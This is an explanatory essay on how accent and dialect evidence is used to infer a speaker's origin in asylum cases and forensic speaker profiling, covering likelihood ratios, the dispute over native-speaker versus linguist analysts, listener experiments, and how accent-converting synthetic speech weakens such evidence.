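# Accent and dialect evidence of a speaker's origin when synthetic voices can imitate accents

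## How accent and dialect are used to infer where a speaker comes from

People who grow up in the same place tend to speak alike, and a listener who knows the local speech can often tell within a few sentences roughly where a stranger grew up. Asylum offices and police forces make formal use of this. An asylum office may record an applicant who has no passport and ask a language analyst whether the applicant speaks like people from the country they claim to have fled. Officials call this language analysis for the determination of origin, or LADO; Dutch and European Union documents also use LAAP. Police who hold a recording of an unidentified caller may ask a phonetician, a specialist in speech sounds, which region the caller probably comes from. In both cases the expert infers upbringing from speech, assuming that the person on the recording learned the accent, usually as a child, by living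 among people who spoke that way. Until recently this assumption hardly needed stating, but software can now produce speech in an accent that the person behind the recording never learned.

### Accent, dialect and the features analysts listen for

An accent is the way a speaker pronounces a language, including its melody and rhythm. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Definitions vary slightly. The University of Sheffield uses "dialect" for grammar and vocabulary and "accent" for pronunciation, while a text from Indiana University treats an accent as the pronunciation that goes with a dialect. By any of these definitions, everyone has an accent, including speakers of the standard variety.

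Analysts listen for sounds that vary by region, such as the r in "park". Most speakers in Scotland, Ireland and the United States pronounce it, while most in the south-east of England leave it out and lengthen the vowel. Analysts also listen for the h at the start of "house". In the north-east of England, dropping it marks the dialects south of Newcastle upon Tyne, as Foulkes, French and Wilson note in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling* (2019). Dialects also differ in their words. Americans, for example, ask for "soda" in some regions and "pop" in others.

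A single feature seldom reveals much about where a speaker comes from. Someone who pronounces the r in "park" could come from Glasgow, Dublin or Chicago. Foulkes, French and Wilson describe a speaker who makes the s in "sit" with the tongue close to the upper teeth instead of further back. This may be a lisp, or it may be a trace of Castilian Spanish or Bengali, where an s is normally made this way. So analysts look at which features occur together, and when a recording contains only a few, they should be less confident and name the other possible explanations.

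In 2005, British police arrested a man as he entered the country on a fake passport in the name of Christopher Buckingham, a child who had died in 1963. He claimed to be a British lord and would not explain himself. A television company later asked Foulkes and colleagues to analyse the recording of his police interview. He spoke mostly in the standard accent of south-eastern England, but he sometimes pronounced the r in words such as "car". He said "news" without the y sound that British speakers usually put after the n, and he sounded the l in the name "Palmer". He also ended "Buckingham" in a full "ham" or "hum", where British speakers reduce the syllable to something like "um". The team concluded that he was probably North American, most likely from the United States. A few days after they reported, a woman in Florida recognised him from a photograph as her brother, Charles Stopford.

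### Profiling and comparison

Speaker profiling means inferring facts about an unknown speaker, such as region or first language, from a recording. Foulkes and colleagues reproduce a list of ten things an analyst can in principle infer from a voice. Besides region, the list includes sex, social and educational background, the influence of another language, intoxication, disguise and, with reservations, age. Inferring all ten from one recording would be very unusual.

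Speaker comparison is a different task, in which the analyst judges whether the same person is speaking in two recordings, such as a ransom call and a police interview with a suspect. It is the most common job in the field, according to the University of York's *Forensic speech science explained*. A profile describes a group that may have a million members, so two brothers from the same street could have identical regional profiles, but a good comparison should still tell them apart.

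A famous English case involved both profiling and voice comparison. In the 1970s West Yorkshire Police received a tape from a man they took to be the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis profiled the speaker, placing his accent in Sunderland, on the north-east coast, and eventually in its northern suburbs, but this could not identify him. The tape turned out to be a hoax. In 2005 DNA led police to John Humble, who lived within two miles of the area Ellis had picked out, and experts could then compare Humble's voice with the one on the tape.

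Profiling can involve verification, in which the analyst tests a specific claim about the speaker's background, or classification, in which the analyst has no claim to test and must work out where the speaker might come from. Classification is nearly always harder. The Stopford case began as verification, because the television company wanted to know whether the man was Australian, South African or Eastern European. Foulkes and colleagues could reject all three ideas fairly easily. Finding the right answer was harder, even though British and American English are probably the best documented varieties in the world. They consulted seven outside specialists, and one, a Canadian, leaned towards a non-standard British dialect.

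### Asylum claims and unknown voices

LADO is profiling applied to asylum applicants, usually to verify a claimed origin. If an official has reason to doubt that an applicant comes from Syria, for example, an analyst tests whether the applicant speaks a Syrian variety of Arabic or Kurdish or one from somewhere else.

Countries analyse asylum applicants' speech in different ways. The Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026) sets out the British procedure for its staff. The applicant talks for 20 to 30 minutes over Microsoft Teams with an analyst from a private contractor, which records the conversation. The analyst treats the claimed origin as a hypothesis and grades how well the applicant's speech fits the claimed language community on a five-step scale, from "highly likely aligns" to "highly unlikely aligns". If the fit is poor, the analyst may propose another community and grade that too.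 Officials may not base a decision on the language report alone. Linguists dispute how far speech shows origin because, as the University of Manchester's *Language analysis in asylum applications* points out, people also pick up the speech of parents from another city and of places they have passed through.

In criminal cases, investigators usually have a recording but no claim about the speaker's origin to test and nobody to question. Foulkes and colleagues list intercepted phone calls, voicemail messages, recordings from bugged buildings and cars, and videos in which the robbers wear masks or the offender stays off camera. When police have no suspect and the images don't help, they ask for a speaker profile as a lead to narrow the search. French's laboratory has handled between 5 and 20 profiling cases a year since the late 1980s.

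The material in a voicemail is also worse than in an asylum interview, where a skilled interviewer can steer the talk towards words that differ between regions. With a voicemail, the phonetician has only what the caller happened to say, and much of the sound of an s or a t is often missing because traditional telephone systems carry only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz (Morrison and Enzinger, *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, 2019).

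### The likelihood ratio

An analyst who hears the expected features still has to judge how strongly they support a particular origin. Many forensic statisticians think the right measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed speech is under one hypothesis than under its rival. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), the international standard on interpreting forensic findings, includes it among the types of opinion an expert can give.

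Suppose an applicant claims to come from a particular region, and the analyst hears a cluster of features in the recording. If 80% of speakers from that region have the cluster, and 1% of the other people who might make the same claim also have it, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80. This means the cluster is 80 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

This is not yet the probability that the claim is true. To get that, the decision-maker needs the odds before hearing the language evidence, the prior odds, and multiplies:

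prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose the rest of the file leaves the official thinking the applicant's claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Among 1,000 applicants like this one, 200 come from the region and 800 do not. Of the 200, 160 have the features, and of the 800, only 8 do. So 160 of the 168 applicants with the features, about 95%, come from the region. The same result follows from multiplying the odds by 80, since the features are 80 times as common among people from the region, which gives 20 to 1.

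If the features are absent, that counts against the claim, though less strongly than their presence would support it. The ratio is then 0.20 divided by 0.99, or about one fifth, so odds of 1 to 4 fall to about 1 to 20.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds, which the analyst does not supply. Morrison and Enzinger imagine a crime on an island of 101 people, one of whom is the defendant. Before any evidence, the odds that the defendant is the voice on the recording are 1 to 100, and a likelihood ratio of 5 raises them to 1 to 20. Suppose instead that the court already knows the voice is male, and that the defendant is a man and half the other islanders are women. The odds then start at 1 to 50, and the same ratio raises them to 1 to 10. In the asylum example, starting odds of 1 to 100 and a ratio of 80 would leave the claim slightly less likely than not.

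The 1% is the most doubtful figure in the example because it depends entirely on who the "others" are. If the realistic alternative is that the applicant grew up just across a border, where 40% of people have the same features, the ratio drops from 80 to 2, and odds of 1 to 4 rise only to 1 to 2. Many LADO cases are like this, because LADO is mainly used to distinguish related varieties of languages spoken on both sides of a border.

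An analyst can multiply the ratios for different features only if the features occur independently of each other within each group. Two features that always occur together provide no more evidence than one.

Real cases rarely come with such exact percentages. Linguists have described some languages in great detail and others hardly at all, so the analyst often has to estimate, and may report the result in words instead of numbers. Morrison and Enzinger object that different readers understand a phrase such as "much more probable" differently. An official could also easily read the Home Office scale's phrase "highly likely aligns" as a verdict on the claim rather than a statement of how far the speech should shift the odds.

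### Synthetic voices

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into speech. A voice clone is a synthetic voice made to resemble a particular person from a short recording. Voice conversion (VC) software makes one person's speech sound like another person's. King (2026) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that developers have blurred the boundaries between these tools, and that some conversion systems change a property other than identity, such as accent.

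Accent conversion can change a speaker's accent separately from their voice, although the two normally go together. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alters the pronunciation of English speech while trying to keep the words, voice and timing. Kim and colleagues had film dubbing in mind, where a Korean actor's own voice could deliver English dialogue in a Korean accent even if the English recording began with an American one. *Multi-sample Synthetic Supervision for Accent Conversion* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work with six target accents. Results are still uneven. By Kim and colleagues' own measure, only 13.3% of their conversions from native to foreign-accented English came closest to the requested accent.

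An accent is ordinarily evidence of a person's past because people get their accents from those they learned to speak among and find them hard to change. Someone using text-to-speech chooses an accent by picking a voice or supplying a sample, so an analyst could correctly identify the accent's region and learn nothing about where the user grew up. With a cloned voice, the accent may point to the home of the person whose voice the user copied. With voice conversion, the voice may come from one person and the words, perhaps with some of the pronunciation, from another.

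The 80% and the 1% in the worked example count people talking in their own voices, so the 1% leaves out outsiders who use software to imitate the accent. How much that matters depends partly on how the recording was made. An asylum applicant in Britain talks to the analyst live, and an official can watch, but police who receive a voicemail haven't seen anyone speak.

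## The theoretical argument over reading origin from speech

Linguists disagreed about how much speech reveals about a person's origin long before software could imitate an accent. Nearly all accept that upbringing shapes speech, but they disagree about who can infer a speaker's upbringing from a short recording and which question the analyst should answer.

### Why a childhood leaves traces

Children learn the regular patterns of the speech around them. *Duly verified?* (Matras, 2018) gives an example from the Arabic of Aleppo. Many nouns that end in -a in Standard Arabic end in -e there, so "school" is *madrase*. The -a stays after certain consonants made at the back of the mouth, as in *hadiqa*, "park". In Cairo the ending is always -a. A child in Aleppo learns the pattern and its exceptions together, probably without noticing either. An adult from Cairo who wanted to pass as Syrian would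 have to notice the -e and then work out where not to use it.

Negation works similarly. Syrians say *mu* before an adjective or noun ("not hungry") and *ma* before a verb. Egyptians say *mish* where Syrians say *mu*. Someone who knows only that *mu* is the Syrian word can easily put it before verbs too, where neither Syrians nor Egyptians use it.

Many early speech habits last. Even advanced speakers of a second language usually keep traces of their first, and Charles Stopford still pronounced an occasional r while posing as an English lord. People presumably find it easiest to change the features they notice. Matras suggests that an Egyptian could adopt a typical Syrian greeting more easily than Syrian word stress, but he notes that linguists have done little detailed research on which features Arabic speakers notice.

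### What speech cannot show

A person's speech carries marks of the communities they have lived in, which linguists call their places of socialisation. Nationality is a legal status that people can hold without ever having lived in the country. Some dialects also cross borders. Matras's team at Manchester recorded speakers of Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish, in Syria and Iraq. Speakers from Mosul in Iraq and Kobane in Syria say *xarin* for "food", while those from Zakho in Iraq and Qamishli in Syria say *xwarin*. In one asylum interview, the Syrian interviewer used both forms in the same sentence.

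Displacement mixes dialects further. Matras (2025), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, describes a Kurdish applicant from a village two kilometres from the Iraqi border, who said his family had moved to a refugee camp in Iraq when he was eight. He said "my mother" in a way more typical of Syria and "here" in the Iraqi way. Someone with his history might well talk like that, but so might someone who grew up just across the border.

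Families can also speak more than one variety of a language. A teenager who said he came from Qamishli had an Iraqi mother who spoke to him in Sorani, another variety of Kurdish. He had been speaking Kurmanji for about five minutes when the interviewer told him to go on in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". He hesitated, explained about his mother, got no further guidance and switched to Sorani. The analysts then reported that he could not speak Kurmanji.

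People also adjust their speech to their listener and to the formality of the occasion. A Syrian who says *sine* for "year" at home may say *sana* to an official because that is the Standard Arabic form. It is also the Egyptian form, so it can be mistaken for evidence that the speaker grew up in Egypt. The University of Essex's *Improving language analysis to create a fairer system for asylum seekers* reports that a person's native language can also change when they live among speakers of another, particularly if they are young.

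In the earlier worked example, moving and mixing would lower the share of genuine applicants who have the expected features, so the absence of those features would count for less against a claim.

### The 2004 guidelines

The Language and National Origin Group, nineteen linguists from six countries, published its *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* in June 2004 to advise governments on these problems. The guidelines have eleven points, and the British Association for Applied Linguistics has endorsed them.

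The group accepts language analysis within limits. A linguist may draw conclusions about the country of a speaker's socialisation, and officials may weigh these with other evidence when they decide on nationality. Linguists should not decide nationality, and officials should not ask them to. Linguists may insist on a better recording or decline to give an opinion. They should show a court their qualifications, but may keep them confidential from the applicant and from the country the applicant fled.

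The group says linguists may call a conclusion possible, likely or highly unlikely, but should refuse to say, for instance, that they are 95% certain where someone was socialised, because this kind of analysis does not lend itself to statistics. Supporters of the likelihood ratio would also reject the 95% figure, because nobody can give one without starting odds. But the same objection applies to "highly likely", which the group recommends, because that is also a statement about where the person grew up.

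The group's strictest rule concerns borders. Where people speak related varieties in more than one country, the group says analysis may identify the region where a speaker was socialised but not the nation. The analyst should be able to name in advance the features that reliably separate the regional varieties, and to elicit them without distortion. If no such features exist, or they don't occur in the recording, the analyst should conclude that language cannot help. This rule affects a large share of LADO work.

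The group also considers it unreasonable, in many situations, to expect an applicant to speak one unmixed variety. Many families use several every day, and speakers often switch between them without noticing. The group adds that linguists have been unable to determine how far people can consciously control such choices, which makes it hard either to accuse an applicant of faking or to rule faking out. Interviews in a second language, or with an interpreter who speaks a different dialect, need particular care.

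Finally, only qualified linguists should judge, and they need expertise in the particular language, including how it differs from neighbouring languages. The group compares an untrained native speaker to a tennis player who plays very well but cannot analyse the muscle and joint movements involved.

### Who should judge

Some phoneticians thought this last rule undervalued native speakers. In a 2009 entry in its *Resolutions*, the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA) recognised the contributions of both linguists with in-depth research knowledge of the language and trained native speakers working under a linguist's supervision. It added that neither a linguist nor a native speaker is automatically a qualified analyst, and recommended specific training and testing.

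Nolan (2012), in *Degrees of freedom in speech production*, bases a case for native speakers on how speech is physically produced. The vocal organs can move in an enormous number of ways, and people learn to coordinate them by imitating those around them. Phonetic symbols record only part of the result. Two languages may share a symbol for a consonant that their speakers time and shape differently. *Phonetic degrees of freedom*, a summary of the argument, compares linguists' descriptions to a tennis commentator's "serve" and "backhand", which leave out most of what the player's body is doing. A native listener may hear some of what linguists' descriptions omit, and people have always judged from speech whether a stranger is "one of us". Nolan admits that nobody has shown how far this judgement depends on such fine detail, but he thinks native speakers should have the benefit of the doubt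 until someone disproves the case for them.

This is a good reason to expect native speakers to hear things that linguists miss, but a weaker reason to trust a particular analyst. The argument works best for a listener's own community, but a company's analyst from one Syrian town may assess applicants from all over Syria. And if the details are too fine for phonetic categories, the listener cannot write them down for a judge to check. Matras quotes a native-speaker analyst who called an applicant "pure Egyptian" based on his melody, accent and way of speaking, and gave no examples. If Nolan is right, the analyst may have heard something real, but a reader of the report cannot tell unless someone has tested how often that analyst is right about speakers of known origin.

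The best argument for using trained linguists is that others can check their reasoning. If a linguist reports that a speaker says *madrase* but *hadiqa*, a second linguist can listen to the recording and look up where people talk like that. Linguists also know about speech outside their home region. Speakers of Syrian Kurmanji recognise and name local varieties, as Matras points out, but they have not compiled the tables of features that an analyst needs to compare them. Native speakers may also have firm ideas about how people at home ought to talk and mistake ordinary variation for a sign of fraud.

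Linguists can also make mistakes. Cambier-Langeveld (2010), in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis*, examined eight reports and blamed their problems on the analysts' lack of native competence. Fraser (2011), replying under the same title, showed that those analysts did not meet the requirements of the 2004 guidelines either. If so, the eight reports are poor evidence about properly qualified linguists. Verrips (2011), in *LADO and the pressure to draw strong conclusions*, also rejected the claim that reliable analysis requires native competence. Cambier-Langeveld (2012), in *Clarification of the issues in language analysis*, maintained that the cases were relevant to the guidelines.

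One compromise is to have a native speaker judge the speech by ear under the supervision of a linguist, who supplies the method. According to Fraser, in *The role of native speakers in LADO*, there is general agreement that untrained native speakers should not be responsible for the conclusions. Fraser sees the supervisor as the weak point, because a linguist who doesn't know the language has to decide how much confidence to place in someone else's impression of it. Fraser asks under what conditions, if any, this can be done responsibly.

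A native speaker with a degree in the dialectology of the language would meet both sides' requirements. Matras's team at Manchester included such people, but they are scarcer and more expensive. Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, disagree with Matras about much else, but they calculate that the Home Office paid an average of about £252 per report and say the price should at least double.

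Experiments would have to show which arrangement leads to the fewest mistakes. Hoskin (2022), in *Shifting the Burden*, found remarkably little directly relevant experimental work, given how much the experts disagree.

### Matras's objection to paired hypotheses

Verified, a Stockholm company, has analysed Syrian applicants' speech for the Home Office. In the reports that Matras examined, it tested each recording against two hypotheses, usually with a different native-speaker analyst for each. The first was that the applicant spoke the variety of the place he claimed to come from, and the second was that he spoke a named alternative. The alternative was always the dialect of Cairo for Arabic speakers and, with one exception, a variety found in northern Iraq and south-eastern Turkey for Kurmanji speakers.

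Matras objects that such a pair cannot account for someone who grew up in one place and then lived in another. If a young man spent his childhood in Syria and his early teens in Egypt, every Egyptian form in his speech counts against Syria. The pair also leaves out other explanations. If Egypt is the only alternative to Syria, *mish* is evidence for Egypt, but people also say *mish* in Palestine and much of North Africa. Hearing *mish* together with a hard g where Syrians have a j sound narrows the possibilities more than hearing *mish* twenty times, because Egyptians combine the two and Palestinians do not.

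Matras proposes starting instead from an "open hypothesis", for example that the applicant speaks any possible dialect of Arabic. A linguist who knows the language lists the features in the recording, maps where each occurs and looks for where those areas overlap. The recording has to include connected storytelling, because questions about local dishes and buildings tend to produce lists of nouns. Matras's questions prompt applicants to tell a story from a grandmother or describe a time when they were scared.

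The applicant also translates phrases that bring out regional differences, about a hundred in Matras's example. Someone other than the linguist reads out the questions and phrases in Standard Arabic, and the linguist discards answers that just echo the prompt. The linguist then compares the remaining answers with a public database of speakers from known places. In one case, the applicant and the database speaker from Daraa in southern Syria both said *juʕan* for "hungry", while the Egyptian sample had *gaʕan* (ʕ is a consonant made in the throat). Finally, the linguist considers whether the whole pattern makes the applicant's account of his life plausible.

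### The reply

Hoskin and colleagues say that Matras has mistaken the task. An official wants a particular claim verified, whereas an open search for the speaker's origin is classification. They also doubt that the method is really open, because its last step is to ask whether the findings fit the applicant's story. Their main objection is that a good fit with one story does not measure how strongly the evidence supports it. An applicant's speech may have many features of Syrian Arabic, but if Jordanians share them all, they do not help distinguish a Syrian from a Jordanian. Without a likelihood ratio, which needs a rival hypothesis, the analyst can say only that the claim has not been ruled out, and risks treating every finding as confirmation.

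They make the same criticism of Verified. According to the company's own documents, it formulated an alternative only after finding the applicant's claim implausible, so a report in the applicant's favour did not compare the claim with any alternative. They doubt that Verified used Egypt as a default because, according to an earlier account by Hoskin, the company based each alternative on its analyst's judgement of the applicant's likely background. They could not check this because Matras declined to release his data, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations.

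They also worry about stories that change to fit the evidence. A woman told the Dutch authorities that she had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. The official analysts found non-native features in her Kurmanji. A second expert, for her side, then relied on a new suggestion that she might have spoken Assyrian as a child, and concluded that her speech fitted her account. Adding to an account in this way can explain away almost any mismatch.

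Hoskin and colleagues are right that the strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. But the forensic principle they cite calls for at least one pair of hypotheses, so an analyst can use more than two, and each can describe a complicated life. An analyst could compare "grew up in Syria, then lived in Egypt" with "grew up in Egypt and is imitating Syrian speech", and then add hypotheses involving Palestine or a Syrian family in Cairo. Much of Matras's complaint is about badly chosen hypotheses.

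### One applicant under both approaches

Both sides discuss a 17-year-old applicant who said that he had grown up in a village near Damascus, left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and now shared a flat with an Egyptian. In the recording he says "you bring" with an Egyptian hard g and immediately corrects it to the Syrian j. He also replaces the g with a j in *inglizi*, "English", a loanword in which the g was correct. He stresses the last syllable of *mintaqa*, "area", where Egyptians stress the second and Syrians the first. He uses *mu* before verbs, in "I didn't understand" and "I didn't work".

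Matras thinks the boy's life story can account for the mixture. The boy may have assumed that the interviewer expected Syrian forms, and tried so hard to suppress Egyptian ones that he produced forms found in neither dialect. Hoskin and colleagues consider this speculation. They say that people usually adapt to other speakers only temporarily, and that lasting change takes long and intensive contact. Testing the explanation would require recordings of many people with similar histories, from before and after the contact, and these are unlikely to exist. Hoskin and colleagues would test only where the boy was first socialised.

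The Egyptian forms do little to distinguish a Syrian who has lived in Egypt from an Egyptian imitating a Syrian, because both would probably use them. The overcorrections are more informative and count somewhat against the boy, because someone who had spoken Syrian Arabic until he was 13 would probably still know to use *ma* before a verb. In 2025 Matras himself listed overcorrection and frequent self-correction among the signs of imitation, which are most convincing when nothing in the person's reported life explains the mixture of dialects. The boy's defence therefore depends on his having lived in Egypt.

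Invented figures show how much the choice of hypothesis matters. If 60% of Egyptians imitating Syrian speech would talk like this, and 30% of Syrians with the history he describes would, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.60, or one half, which is mild evidence against him. An analyst might instead leave out the time he says he spent in Egypt and test whether he talks like someone who has always lived near Damascus. If only 2% of such people would produce this mixture, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.60, or one thirtieth. Even odds would fall to 1 to 30, although he never claimed to have stayed in Syria.

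An analyst who tests only his first socialisation, as Hoskin and colleagues recommend, still has to account for Egypt, because the share of people from Damascus villages who talk like him depends on where they went afterwards. An analyst who ignores Egypt is assuming that living there didn't change his speech. Including Egypt in the hypothesis doesn't prove that he lived there, so the official has to judge that from other evidence, and should be more sceptical if the speaker first mentioned Egypt after a negative report.

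A better recording might help more than either side's reading of this one. Matras's stories and phrases could show whether the boy follows Syrian patterns that an imitator would be unlikely to notice, such as his district's -e ending and its exceptions. If he got those right without hesitating, imitation would be a much less likely explanation. If he got them wrong, his two years in Egypt would have to account for a large departure from Syrian speech.

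## Tests of human analysts and listeners on real and imitated accents

To measure how often people correctly identify a speaker's origin, researchers have to test them on recordings of speakers whose origin is already known. Few such tests exist, most of them are small, and none reproduces an asylum interview.

### Ghanaian English

In 2009 Kim Wilson, then a master's student at the University of York, ran the first experiment to address the argument between linguists and native speakers. Her later thesis, *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO): An Investigative Study* (Wilson, 2016), describes the experiment using revised figures that she had published with Paul Foulkes.

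In Wilson's test, 42 people listened online to seven speakers of English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria. They used a five-point scale, with "unsure" in the middle, to rate whether each person was speaking Ghanaian English. Some listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics. The others were British linguistics undergraduates, phoneticians with forensic training or experience, and working LADO analysts. These three groups received a three-page description of the sounds of Ghanaian English. Wilson chose this accent because linguists had described it fairly well and she could find speakers easily, not because it matters much in asylum work.

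The Ghanaians did best, with 86% of their answers correct, and the LADO analysts did worst, with 50%. When Wilson and Foulkes excluded the "unsure" answers, the phoneticians scored 81%, close to the Ghanaians, while the students scored 68% and the analysts 55%.

The analysts' score is alarming, but the test differed from their normal work. None of them had expertise in Ghanaian or Nigerian English, the clips were short, and those who usually work with a native speaker had to work without one. At least one commented on the speakers' intonation, although the reference sheet covered vowels and consonants. The score is therefore weak evidence of how an analyst performs in a familiar language. It does suggest that experience in LADO doesn't help much with an unfamiliar accent, which the phoneticians could judge quite well from three pages of notes.

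The percentages are also hard to interpret because most of the speakers were Ghanaian. A listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71%, higher than both the students and the analysts. Every group was more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian, and this tendency was strongest among the analysts. But there were only two Nigerian voices, so one Nigerian who sounded Ghanaian could account for much of the tendency.

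The Ghanaians were much more likely than anyone else to choose the most confident answers, but across all listeners confidence had no significant relationship with accuracy. The groups also misjudged different voices. One clip misled 44% of the Ghanaians and only 10% of the academics, while another misled 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics. Wilson suggests from this that a native speaker and a linguist might do better together. The groups averaged only about ten listeners, though, so 44% is about four people.

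### Four Nigerian accents

*A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers* (Gombe, 2021) describes a larger test, also at York. Listeners heard recordings of Nigerians speaking English and had to identify each speaker's first language, which was Hausa or Kanuri, from the north of the country, or Igbo or Yoruba, from the south.

Gombe recruited 118 listeners: 80 Nigerians without linguistic training (20 from each language group), 25 Nigerian linguists, and 13 phoneticians working in Britain. Each listener heard 18 clips of about 30 seconds, some spontaneous and some read aloud. Each Nigerian accent had four clips, and the other two clips came from a Ghanaian and a Guinean speaker. Listeners chose one of the four accents or "none of the above". The phoneticians had lists of features for each accent, and could use software and take as long as they liked.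 Gombe met the Nigerian listeners in person and had them do the test on a tablet, often with a poor internet connection.

On the 16 Nigerian clips, the untrained Nigerians were right 53% of the time, the Nigerian linguists 58% and the phoneticians 56%. These differences were not statistically significant, and all three groups did far better than guessing.

The Nigerians recognised their own accents much more often than other accents. The untrained listeners recognised 245 of 320 clips by speakers of their own first language, and the linguists 76 of 100, both about 76%. On all the other clips, the untrained listeners scored 42% and the linguists 49%. So sharing the speaker's accent helped a great deal, while a linguistics degree added little. The table shows how often listeners recognised each accent.

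| Accent | Untrained listeners with that first language | Linguists with that first language | Phoneticians in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Igbo | 78% | 92% | 33% |
| Kanuri | 76% | 35% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 71% | 75% | 87% |

The 35% figure for Kanuri linguists comes from five people making 20 judgements in all, so it could easily be due to chance. The results for phoneticians are more informative. Phoneticians recognised Yoruba speakers better than the Yoruba listeners did. Yoruba speakers often drop the h in English words or add one where it doesn't belong, which is easy to describe in writing and easy to hear. Igbo speakers have no such distinctive consonants in English, and the phoneticians recognised only 17 of 52 Igbo clips. Written descriptions can apparently replace a native listener's familiarity with some accents but not others.

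One Hausa speaker never pronounced the th in "the" as a z, as many Hausa speakers do. Twelve of the 13 phoneticians put him in the wrong group, but 16 of the 20 untrained Hausa listeners and all six Hausa linguists recognised him as Hausa, apparently from cues the lists missed. This fits Nolan's argument that native listeners hear more than linguists' descriptions record, though it doesn't show what these listeners heard.

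Native listeners had trouble recognising people who had moved. One Kanuri speaker had spent six years at secondary school in a Hausa-speaking region. Only half of the untrained Kanuri listeners and one of the five Kanuri linguists recognised him. Many asylum applicants have moved at least as much.

Listeners had the most trouble with the Ghanaian and the Guinean. Untrained Nigerians correctly chose "none of the above" in only 33 of 160 attempts, and the phoneticians in 8 of 26, so listeners usually took someone from another West African country for a Nigerian. Two speakers are too few to give a reliable rate, and a menu with four Nigerian options probably encouraged the mistake. Even so, asylum officials have to make this same distinction when they ask whether an applicant really comes from Nigeria.

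The groups also tended to make different kinds of error. By Gombe's count, Nigerian listeners were generally more likely to accept an outsider than to reject a genuine member of their group, and the outsiders they accepted came mostly from the same half of the country. The phoneticians were more likely to reject genuine speakers. In an asylum case, accepting an outsider helps a false claimant, while rejecting a genuine speaker can send a refugee back, so two analysts with the same overall accuracy could do very different amounts of harm.

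### Other comparisons of linguists and native listeners

Gombe also describes two smaller experiments. In 2015 Hedegard asked people to sort Japanese speakers into the accents of Tokyo, Tohoku and Kansai. Native speakers who were also linguists did best, but not significantly better than other native speakers, and linguists who were not native speakers did worst. Pairs made up of a native speaker and a linguist were more cautious when they were wrong. This caution would be useful in casework, where an analyst can decline to give a firm answer.

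In 2016 Bennett tested whether training helped forty listeners who knew little or no Arabic or Turkish to tell Arabic dialects from Turkish and from each other. Those who heard sample recordings and read a description of the differences improved most, and those with no training did worst. Listeners who had studied the linguistics of other foreign languages did no better than the rest, just as the LADO analysts in Wilson's test could not apply their expertise to a language they didn't know.

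Ordinary listeners are still not reliable enough for a tribunal. Fraser reviewed earlier experiments in 2009 and concluded that untrained people had never come close to the accuracy that forensic work needs. But Foulkes and colleagues, citing the phonetician Sylvia Moosmüller, point out that Fraser offered no evidence that linguists judge origin better than native speakers do.

### Dutch cases in which the truth came out

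In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted an amnesty to a group of rejected asylum seekers. Some of them could then tell the authorities who they really were, even if this contradicted their original claims. This allowed the Dutch immigration service to check its language analysts' conclusions in 124 cases.

*The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis* examines eight of these cases, in each of which the applicant had also commissioned a counter-expert report. The official reports came from the agency of the paper's author, Cambier-Langeveld, where a trained native speaker supervised by a linguist did each analysis. Six experts wrote the counter-reports, and only one of them was a native speaker of the language in question.

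All eight applicants had lied about their origin. The official analysts rejected the claim every time and named the right country in six cases. Five of the counter-reports supported the false claim to some degree, and in two the experts found it impossible to tell. Only the native speaker's counter-report rejected the claim, but it did not identify the true origin. That expert heard features of Nigerian Pidgin in an applicant who turned out to be Ghanaian.

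Wilson compares the eight conclusions, and some of the wrong ones were worded with great confidence. One counter-expert wrote that there could "hardly be any doubt" that an applicant from the Republic of Armenia came from the Karabakh area of Azerbaijan. The official analysts made equally confident errors, reporting that a person who claimed to be Saudi could "definitely" be traced to Iraq when the person was Jordanian. Cambier-Langeveld concludes that nobody can infer an analyst's ability from qualifications, language background or confidence, and that the only way to ensure good results is to test that ability.

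These cases have an advantage over the experiments because the interviews were real, the applicants had strong reasons to deceive, and the analysts did not know that anyone would ever check their work. The cases are good evidence that several counter-experts were too willing to accept their clients' stories. Some of these counter-experts used phrases such as "unfortunately" and "I regret to say", which do not belong in an impartial report.

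But the eight cases cannot show how often the official analysts are right. Verrips objected that every applicant in the set had made a false claim which the service had already rejected. An analyst who rejected everyone would have scored eight out of eight. The set contains no genuine applicant whom the service had turned away, which is the error a counter-expert is meant to catch. It is also unlikely to contain anyone who had fooled the official analysts, because such a person would have been more likely to get asylum and so not need the amnesty.

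Eight cases is also a small number. An analyst who wrongly accepts 31% of false claims would still correctly reject eight in a row about one time in 20 (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). So even if the eight cases had been a random sample, a perfect score would not rule out an error rate of nearly a third.

There is also some doubt about the origins that Cambier-Langeveld used to check the reports. She regards them as clear beyond reasonable doubt, but Wilson could not establish how far the authorities had investigated the applicants' new identities. An applicant who feared deportation might have lied again, but most had little reason to, so this is probably a minor weakness.

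### People who imitate an accent

In the Ghanaian and Nigerian experiments, people spoke in their own accents, but a dishonest applicant or a blackmailer on the telephone might fake an accent.

Researchers have often tested listeners on Scottish accents. In a 2008 experiment by Kim, which Gombe summarises, neither phoneticians nor other listeners could tell imitated Scottish accents from real ones. In 2016, however, Jenkins found that listeners who came from Scotland, or had lived there for a long time, identified imitations and genuine accents correctly 78% of the time, compared with 63% for other listeners. Linguists and untrained listeners scored almost the same, 66% and 65%, but Jenkins had asked only for training in linguistics and suggested that future studies recruit people trained in phonetics and dialectology.

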